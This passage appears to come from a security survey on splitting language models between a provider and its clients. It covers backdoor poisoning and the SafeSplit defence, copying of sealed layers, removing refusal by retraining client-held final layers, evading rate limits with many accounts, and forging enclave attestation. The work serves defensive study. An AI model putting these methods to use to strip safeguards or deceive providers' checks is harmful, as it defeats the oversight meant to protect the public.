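Researchers have mostly studied malicious clients with a different goal, which is to plant a backdoor in a model that many clients train together. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes this attack in a U-shaped split. The malicious client trains on both clean and poisoned data, so that the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The server then passes the client's update to the next client. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a variant in which the client trains an extra model to tell clean inputs from triggered ones. This pushes the triggered inputs into a separate region of hidden-state space and makes the backdoor more reliable.

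Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) describe *SafeSplit* as the first defence against such clients in U-shaped training. The clients take turns training the model on their own data. Each passes the first and last layers to the next client, while the middle layers stay on the server. The server cannot see the data or the outer layers, so SafeSplit examines only how the middle layers changed during each turn.

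It calculates two scores. For the first, it treats the change in the weights as a signal, extracts the low frequencies and measures how far they are from those of other recent turns. Earlier research had found that learning a new behaviour mainly affects the low frequencies. The second score measures how quickly the weights change direction. If $B_t$ is the list of middle-layer weights after turn $t$, the angle between successive versions is

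$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

With ten clients, SafeSplit accepts a turn if both of the turn's scores are among the six lowest of the last ten turns. Otherwise, SafeSplit goes back to the most recent turn that passes, and the next client continues from there.

The main tests used small image classifiers and ten clients, two of them malicious. In the first row of the table, the attackers wanted the model to label cars in front of a striped background as birds. In the other rows, the trigger was a small coloured or white rectangle.

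| Images | Backdoor success: no defence | Backdoor success: SafeSplit | Ordinary accuracy: no defence | Ordinary accuracy: SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 classes (striped background) | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Objects, 10 classes | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Clothing | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Objects, 100 classes | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
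| Traffic signs | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit also worked when up to 40% of the clients were malicious. Rieger and colleagues then tested it against attackers who knew the defence and trained the model to keep its scores low. Some of these attackers even knew the server's current weights, but their backdoors never worked. Without an attack, SafeSplit lowered ordinary accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6%.

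These results are strong, but SafeSplit addresses a different problem from the one a language-model provider faces. The largest network tested had 67 million parameters and classified images. SafeSplit also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. When a customer fine-tunes a private copy of the model, there is no honest majority to compare that customer with, and an attacker with many accounts could become the majority.

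Qi and colleagues found that even ordinary training data can weaken refusal, so an honest majority of customers can weaken it too. SafeSplit looks for clients that differ from the majority and would have no basis for rejecting updates if most customers' data had this effect.

Two later defences make related assumptions. *SecureSplit* (2026) assumes that most of the training data is harmless, because an attacker who poisoned most of it would be easy to detect. *ZORRO* (2025) considers malicious clients that work together in a U-shaped split, but assumes they want the model to keep working normally on clean inputs. A client that wants to remove refusal from its own service does not need to hide a trigger.

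In one of the SafeSplit experiments, the malicious clients trained only the final layers on their poisoned data and sent the server no gradients from it. The backdoor failed even without a defence. This is consistent with the finding that training the last few layers can end refusal, because the final part of the network in SafeSplit was usually a single small layer, and the honest clients went on training it afterwards. A hostile client in a split language model keeps its own final layers, and no one else retrains them.

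The simplest protection is never to let client gradients update $f$. A provider that wants to offer deeper customisation could keep a separate version of the lower layers for each customer, so that one customer's training cannot affect another's. Before deploying a new version, the provider could join it to the original $g$ and count how often the combined model refuses harmful requests. This test would catch a crude attempt to remove refusal, but not necessarily a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

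Keeping $f$ frozen also gives less information to someone trying to copy the layers in a U-shaped split. During joint training, the server has to return a gradient at the lower cut that depends on the weights of the middle layers. A client that chooses both the input and $\delta$ therefore learns something about those weights that the hidden states alone do not show. A provider that starts from the first layer returns no gradients, because there are no client layers below it.

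### SOLID and the copying of sealed layers

Huang and colleagues ran the main experiments on copying, using the on-premises design described earlier, in which secure hardware seals a few layers and leaves the rest open. Their method for choosing which layers to seal is called SOLID, and an earlier version was called SCARA. The attacker knows the whole model's design and the open layers' weights, and can send in any text and see both the sealed layers' output vectors and the final answer. If the provider of a split model holds the lower layers, a client has the same access, subject to the provider's gate and limits.

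The attacker replaces the sealed layers with new ones of the same design and random weights, and then trains the copy in one of three ways:

- It trains the whole model to reproduce the original's answers.
- It trains only the replacement layers to reproduce those answers, and leaves the open layers unchanged.
- It trains the replacement layers to reproduce the sealed layers' output vectors.

The experiments covered five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The basic attack used 51,000 examples, half of them school and professional exam questions and half Alpaca instructions. Huang and colleagues scored each copy by its distillation ratio, which is the copy's benchmark score divided by the original's, averaged over tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, code and mathematics. The table gives the results for the first kind of training.

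| Model | Bottom layers sealed by SOLID | Ratio: SOLID | Ratio: every layer sealed | Ratio: only the last layer sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

The other two kinds of training gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B. More data did not help the attacker much against SOLID either. Going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio from 25.3% to 25.8% with the bottom layer sealed, and from 86.5% to 96.9% with only the last layer sealed. The figures at 51,000 examples match those for Llama2-7B.

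The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of Llama2-70B's parameters that SOLID seals. Its table gives 2.50%, which fits two of the 80 layers, while its text gives 1.25%, which would be one layer.

The position of the sealed layers mattered as well as their number. In Llama2-7B, sealing any one layer below about the fourteenth kept the ratio near 20%, and the ratio rose when the sealed layer was higher. In Phi-2, only sealing the lowest pair of layers gave this protection. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions* reports a similar result for Llama2-7B, where sealing one early layer protected against copying about as well as sealing all 32.

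These results favour a provider that holds the lower layers, and splitting the model halfway through its layers would keep many more of them secret than SOLID does. But customers would have less room to adapt the model. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of sealed layers in Llama2-7B from one to five, its accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

### The transition-layer theorem

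Huang and colleagues support their choice of bottom layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per token position. Each layer computes

$$\varphi(X) = X + A(X)\,X,$$

where $A(X)$ contains the attention weights and each of its rows sums to 1. The model has $L$ layers. An attacker has relearned the layer at a fraction $\alpha$ of the depth, and all the others are original. The theorem describes the output, scaled to a fixed size, as $L$ goes to infinity. If the layers' weights are bounded, there is a threshold $\alpha^*$ between 0 and 1 such that:

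- If $\alpha < \alpha^*$ and the relearned weights come from a continuous random distribution, the output has rank one for every input, with probability one. Every position ends up with the same vector, so the output no longer distinguishes one token from another.
- If $\alpha > \alpha^*$, there is some original model whose output has a higher rank for some input, whatever weights the attacker has learned.

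The proof gives $\alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the bound on the weights. If $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is at about 41% of the depth. This "transition layer" is unrelated to the transition depth of refusal.

The collapse happens because attention averages the positions. Each layer doubles the part of the vectors that all positions share, but multiplies the differences between positions by at most $1+\beta$. Over $L$ layers, the differences shrink relative to the shared part by a factor of $\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^L$, which goes to zero as $L$ grows.

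The theorem only weakly supports the experiments. Real models have a limited number of layers, and their feed-forward steps, which the theorem leaves out, can keep the positions apart. In this simplified setting, the same averaging also collapses the output of the original, untampered model, except for special inputs with no common part. A collapsed output therefore doesn't show that the copy is worse than the original. The measured thresholds in Llama2-7B and Phi-2 are better evidence, and they differ so much that a provider would have to test its own model.

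### How hard the copying tests were

The figure for a fully sealed model is the score of a failed copy rather than the highest possible level of security. To copy a fully sealed Llama2-70B, the attacker in these tests had to train a 70-billion-parameter network from random weights on 51,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or at most 26 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train models a tenth of that size.

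A ratio of 22% overstates how much of the original's ability the copy kept, because some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing earns points. On PIQA, where each question has two options, the copy of the fully sealed model scored 63% of the original's score. Guessing would give about that ratio if the original got 80% of the questions right. On code, trivia and mathematics, the copies scored almost nothing. So when SOLID matches full sealing, both copies have failed, and a better attack could still work better against one design than the other.

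The attacker with two sealed layers also started them from random weights. For the first two kinds of training, it used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning a model that already works but probably too low for relearning a layer from scratch. But the same method worked well when only the last layer was sealed, so the bottom layers were harder to relearn this way.

The failure is more surprising for the third kind of training, which used the sealed layers' output vectors directly. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights. If every example had been full length, the client would have received about 107 billion numbers computed by that layer, more than 500 per weight. The attack probably failed because the training method could not use this information, rather than because there was too little of it.

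Huang and colleagues' way of choosing layers also depends on the random start. To avoid running a full attack for each possible choice, SOLID estimates how hard a set of layers $I$ would be to copy from

$$DD(I) = \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\theta_0(I))\big],$$

the model's average error when the layers in $I$ have random weights and no one has begun to retrain them. It seals layers from the bottom up until this error comes within 5% of its value for a fully random model. The justification is that training moves the weights of a large network only a little, so an attack that starts badly also ends badly. Across four models, the estimate correlated strongly with the measured ratios. It failed on OPT-350M, a smaller model in which sealing the middle layers gave the best protection.

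By the same reasoning, an attacker that starts close to the original model should end close to it. If the provider built its model by fine-tuning a published one, the attacker could use the published model's lower layers in place of the ones the provider withholds, and the starting error might be low. Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their random start is a fair assumption for a provider that trained its model from scratch and never published a related model.

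### Attackers who start from a related public model

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* points out that training a large model from scratch is so expensive that a private model probably derives from a public one. *TEESlice* (2024) criticises earlier designs that seal part of a model for overlooking attackers who have public pretrained models.

Later attacks on partly protected models have used this head start. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which secure hardware disguises a model's weights before passing them to an ordinary graphics card. The disguise rescales and shuffles the columns of each weight matrix but leaves their directions unchanged. After fine-tuning, each column still points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public model, so an attacker can match the columns and undo the shuffling. The paper also proposed a stronger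 disguise that adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke that disguise. Every column contained some of the same secret vector, so they could estimate that vector from all the columns together and remove it. They then matched at least 99.92% of the columns to the public model. Their rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack did not need to query the original model.

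Neither attack would work directly against a split provider, because the provider does not give out its weights, even in disguised form. But both attacks depend on fine-tuned weights staying close to the public ones, and a client could use that closeness too. The client could run the public model's lower layers under its own $g$, test how well the combination works, and use the provider's hidden states to correct the difference.

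None of these studies measured how many hidden states that correction would take. To test this directly, a researcher could fine-tune a public model, seal its lower half and give an attacker the public version, the client layers and a limited number of hidden states. The result would matter more to most providers than another study of an attack that starts from random weights.

### Exact recovery of small sealed parts

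Other researchers have copied sealed parts of a network without a related model, but the parts were much smaller. In *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, Folkerts and Tsoutsos attacked a version of GPT-2 in which the server kept one attention head, with about 147,000 weights, and the client ran everything else. The client encrypted its inputs so that the server could compute on them without reading them.

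Folkerts and Tsoutsos sent random numbers to the server and trained a copy of the head on the outputs. The copy's mean squared error was 0.0020 with 1,000 queries and fell only to 0.0018 with up to 50,000, which they attribute to rounding in the encrypted version. They note that 1,000 queries would fit in a single long prompt. The encryption helped the attacker because the server could not detect that the inputs were meaningless.

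Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered the weights of a whole layer, both attention and feed-forward. They first worked out the combined effect of the attention heads, then the feed-forward weights, then each head separately, and then adjusted everything to fit the layer's outputs. Recovering the largest layer, which had about a million weights, took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%, even when the original ran at the low precision common in practice.

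These were artificial layers, about 200 times smaller than one layer of Llama2-7B. If the number of queries per weight stayed the same, copying one Llama2-7B layer would take 52 to 95 million queries, or about three to five years at 50,000 queries a day. The lower half of the model has 16 layers. Zheng and colleagues describe another recent attack, by Lin and co-authors, that recovers several layers at once. It needs the final hidden state at every position, which a split client does receive, but it also needs numbers far more precise than a provider would send. Lin and co-authors tested it only on small artificial models.

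In both of these layer-recovery attacks, the attacker can choose any vectors as input, as a client in a U-shaped split can. If the client can send only tokens, the first layer receives only entries from the embedding table, about 32,000 of them in Mistral 7B. A provider can therefore make exact copying harder by holding the lowest layers and accepting only tokens.

### Rate limits against copying

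A daily limit of 50,000 hidden states could do much more to prevent copying than to stop a client from removing refusal. The refusal attack needs less than one day's quota. Collecting Huang and colleagues' 51,000 examples would take up to 26 million hidden states, or about 17 months of quota, and 500,000 examples would take 14 years. An attacker with 100 accounts could collect the smaller set in under a week, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks identities.

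An attacker who wants help with only one dangerous subject could also collect hidden states for that subject alone and ignore how the copy performs on everything else. None of the copying experiments tested how many examples this would take. The distillation ratio averages over general subjects, and Huang and colleagues trained their copies on general text. A provider might notice this attack sooner than general copying, though, because an account that sends thousands of questions on one dangerous subject is likely to trigger the gate.

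## What deployed systems and trusted hardware show

Laboratory attacks show what a hostile client could do, but not what providers and users do in practice. Researchers have built a few working split systems, mostly to protect users' privacy rather than to enforce a provider's rules. These systems can be compared with two more familiar arrangements, open-weight models, where the user holds every layer, and hosted services, where the user holds none. Trusted hardware, which can run a program that the machine's owner can't alter, might let a provider regain some control over layers on a user's machine.

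### Working split systems

In Cunningham's split of Mistral 7B, a rented cloud machine runs layers 2 to 29 and the client's local machine runs layers 0, 1, 30 and 31, so the client controls the last two layers. Retraining that many layers was enough to cut refusals to 13% or less in four of the six models that Lee and colleagues attacked.

When the client guessed several tokens ahead, Cunningham measured 8.7 to 9.3 tokens a second on Mistral 7B over a link with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, was only slightly slower, at 7.8 to 8.7, because most of the time was still spent waiting for the network. He estimates that a 405-billion-parameter model would need 100 to 200 milliseconds of cloud computation per token. The network delay would then be a smaller share of the total time, so splitting would slow generation relatively little for the large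 models that a provider has most reason to keep secret.

Cunningham built the system for privacy. He trusts the local machine, and his threat model includes no policy on harmful requests. He also advises organisations to fine-tune their local layers, so that the server lacks a matching copy and can't easily reconstruct their text. A provider trying to enforce refusal would instead need to know what the local layers were.

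Yang and colleagues' system, RAC, has the same U-shape and also trusts the local device. It serves agents, models that call software tools and act on the results. Prompts and tool calls stay on the user's device, so the server can't directly see what the agent does. Compressing the hidden states shortened the average wait for the first token by a factor of 1.24 to 2.72 across nine combinations of model and network link.

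Part of that compression comes from a small one-layer network that predicts each hidden state from earlier ones, so the sender transmits only a correction. A hostile client might try to use such a predictor to continue an answer after the provider's gate closes. Yang and colleagues did not test how long the predictions stay useful without corrections.

Cunningham also describes Petals, a network of consumer graphics cards that each run some layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Together they run the model at about one step per second. Petals shows that strangers can share the work of running a very large model over the internet. It provides little evidence about enforcement, because BLOOM's weights are public and a user refused by one machine could run the same layers elsewhere.

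None of these systems is a commercial service in which the provider runs the lower layers and the customer runs the rest. No provider is publicly known to offer one, though a company could have such an arrangement under a private contract. Yang and colleagues write that most current language-model services run entirely in the cloud.

### When users hold every layer

People who have all of a model's weights often remove its refusals and share the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such original models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025. After a new tool automated the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

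Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 uploads. 10a Labs found copies of those models still in circulation, so removing an original upload does little once other people have copied it.

The exact numbers are uncertain. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify each upload once and did not measure how often it was wrong. It also counted uploads, so it may have counted the same weights more than once. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of these altered models as violating its content policy. The total of 11,598 is close to 10a Labs' later count of 11,635 originals and copies combined, but the studies cover different periods and use different methods, so neither confirms the other's figure.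 Both still suggest that there are thousands of altered models.

Neither count measures how the models behave or what harm they do. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. It also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

For a split provider, the copying matters more than the totals. Retraining the client layers takes some skill and data, but only one client has to do it, because that client could publish the altered layers for every other customer of the same model to download. The file would be smaller than a whole model and just as hard to withdraw.

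Unlike an altered open model, the shared layers would not work without the provider's hidden states. Each user would still need an account and be subject to the provider's logging and checks, and the provider might break the shared layers for everyone by changing the lower ones. The Hugging Face counts can't show how many people would use altered layers under those conditions, because nobody logs the prompts people give models on their own computers.

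### When users hold no layers

A hosted service keeps every layer on its own machines, but its answers can still reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the output projection of two OpenAI models through the public interface. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the weights afterwards.

The attack relies on a difference in size. Let $d$ be the length of a hidden state and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is much larger. The output projection $W$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and the scores for a final hidden state $h$ are $z = Wh$. For $n$ different prompts, the score lists form the columns of a matrix

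$$Z = WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states. However many prompts the attacker sends, $Z$ has at most $d$ independent columns. If hidden states had only two numbers, for example, any third list of scores would be a combination of the first two. The point at which new prompts stop adding independent columns therefore reveals $d$.

From the same matrix, the attacker gets $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. The attacker therefore learns the projection but not the coordinate system the model uses for its hidden states.

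The interfaces let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full list of scores, which the interfaces did not show.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding the length | Cost of the whole projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
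| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues found the lengths for the last three models but did not extract the projections. OpenAI confirmed the lengths and asked them not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. The paper does not list the changes, but compares them to its own suggestions, such as adding noise to the scores or barring users from combining the two features. Barring the combination would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Because the models ran on the companies' own machines, each company could change its interface for every user.

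A split provider could not use these defences to protect the output projection, because the client already holds it as part of $g$. The attack tested whether the layer could be kept secret, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it once stolen. The case shows that a provider can respond to a leak in a hosted service, but not whether a provider could stop misuse when the client runs the final layers.

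### Why hidden states give away more than scores

The best attack on the hosted models revealed about four scores per query. A babbage hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so even someone who already knew $W$ would need roughly 500 queries to work out one state. A client that runs the final layers receives every hidden state in full.

A client that runs the final layers also receives states from deeper inside the model. If the cut comes after layer 24 of 32, the client receives that layer's output directly. On a hosted service, scores reveal only the final hidden state, so an attacker would have to work backwards through eight more layers to learn the same output, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past even one layer.

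The rank calculation works because the list of scores is much longer than the hidden state that produced it. It doesn't extend to the provider's layers, because a transformer layer's input and output vectors have the same length. A client that wanted to copy those layers would need other methods, like those that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Sealing the client layers in trusted hardware

The replacement argument depends on the client being able to read and change $g$. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to prevent that by using hardware to isolate a program and its memory, so that even the operating system can't read or alter them. One use listed in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is installing a model on a customer's premises without revealing the weights to the customer. Huang and colleagues put the bottom layers in an enclave to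 prevent copying. A split provider would instead put the top layers in one, to prevent tampering.

The provider also needs proof that the client is really running the sealed version. Remote attestation supplies it, by having the hardware sign a statement about which code is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the method for whole models. In a split, it could work like this:

1. The client's machine loads the approved $g$ into an enclave, along with the sampling program and an output filter.
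2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key that the machine's owner can't read.
3. The provider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved.
4. If they match, the provider encrypts each hidden state so that only that enclave can decrypt it.
5. The enclave runs the client layers, picks a token and returns it to the provider. It releases text to the user only after the filter has checked it.

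If the hardware remained secure, the provider would regain control of the output filter, the sampling rules, the watermark and any part of refusal implemented in $g$. The tokens fed back into the model would also match the text that leaves the enclave. A prompt that tricks the ordinary model would still work, because attestation confirms which code is running but not that the code is safe.

Customisation would become harder because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the provider would have to approve each customer's version of $g$. The provider could ask the customer to train inside the enclave too, and test how often the fine-tuned version refuses harmful requests before releasing any hidden states to it.

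Google offers something close to this for an entire model. *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (Buck) describes an April 2026 preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts the model where customers keep their sensitive data. NVIDIA's protected mode hides prompts and fine-tuning data from the machines' operators. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, it also protects the model's owner against unauthorised access and tampering.

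The product shows that at least one major developer will place a closed model on hardware outside its own data centres. The product doesn't split the model between provider and customer, and neither account tests whether a determined customer could bypass the protection. A split would limit the damage if the protection failed, because the customer would obtain only the client layers.

### What the protection costs in speed

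Enclaves slow a model down because the hardware has to encrypt data as it moves between components. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Llama 2 models in enclaves on Intel server processors. On a single processor, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by less than 10%, and the delay per token rose by less than 20%. On NVIDIA's H100 graphics card, throughput fell by 4 to 8%.

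*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger slowdowns on the same type of card. The wait for the first token rose by 21.8% with Mistral 7B and by 27.8% with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Total throughput fell by about 15% and 17.5%, respectively. The paper gives the throughput drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal one.

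Software may explain much of the variation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a performance loss on NVIDIA's newer B200 cards of about 1 to 3% with well-tuned software and 30 to 40% with standard software. Each task that the processor submits to the graphics card took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In a synthetic test with 181 such tasks per token step, submitting them one at a time made the step take 2.4 times as long, while bundling them into one submission reduced the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this kind of protection, and they measured speed but not security.

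The overhead from an enclave would be small in a split like Cunningham's, where local computation took 26 of the 120 milliseconds per token. If the enclave made that computation 25% slower, each token would take about 5% longer.

That estimate assumes the user has suitable hardware. All three benchmarks used server processors or data-centre graphics cards, while Cunningham's local machine had a consumer card. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the version of its SGX enclaves for ordinary computers. Sealed client layers are therefore a more realistic option for a company with its own servers than for someone with a laptop.

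### How attackers have broken the hardware

An enclave has to keep secrets from the person who owns the machine, and recent attacks have repeatedly defeated that protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false statements about what a machine was running. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs on a graphics card with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, weeks after the release of two others.

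In a split, a forged statement would pass the provider's check at step 3. The provider would then send its hidden states to whatever program the client chose, believing that the original $g$ and its filter were in place. A provider that relied on attestation and dropped its own prompt checks would be worse off than one that had never trusted the client.

A software update can't fix the weakness, because it comes from the way current server processors encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change this on existing chips, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The discontinued consumer version of SGX resisted this type of attack, but it was slower and could protect much less memory.

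Manufacturers say that server enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks, and they expect the data centre's operator to guard the machine. That expectation fails in a split, where the possible attacker may own the building. A RAND report on securing model weights, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires enclaves to resist physical attacks at its two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. The server enclaves that Chuang and colleagues broke do not meet that requirement.

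*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, with no physical access needed, on the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP protection. The attack extracts a root secret behind the keys that sign attestation statements. A provider could refuse to serve those processors, but would have to keep its list of acceptable hardware up to date.

Attackers can also extract information without breaking into the machine. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model. From the electromagnetic signals alone, they estimated the model's final hidden state and used it to identify the next token. They were right 94.3% of the time for words in their training data. For new words, the correct token was among the top 100 of 128,000 candidates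 67% of the time. The estimated hidden states also revealed the gist of users' prompts.

The experiment by Alhalawani and colleagues shows that a device in an attacker's hands can reveal a hidden state without any access to its software. An enclave that hides memory but not electromagnetic signals might leak in the same way, though they did not test one. Their aim was to spy on a user rather than to defeat a provider, and they trained their attack on a reference device and worked with very short replies.

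### Checking where the machine is

Because the physical attacks need access to the machine, some services now check where the machine is as well as what it is running. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. A provider can then compare the certificate with the identifier in the attestation statement. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about 5 milliseconds to each verification.

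The identifier could also strengthen a split provider's rate limits. A customer can open many accounts cheaply, but if the provider counted hidden states per chip, the customer would need a separate server processor for each account. A stolen attestation key is still tied to the chip it came from, so the provider could block that chip once it discovered the theft.

Neither measure protects against a customer who attacks the machine they are meant to guard. TEE Anchor assumes attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and leaves the organisation responsible for securing them. It would help against an outsider who pretends to belong to a trusted hospital, but not against a hospital that opened up its own server. A provider could accept only machines in a cloud data centre run by a company it trusts. This would make the enclave harder to break, but the final layers would no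 longer run on hardware the user controls.
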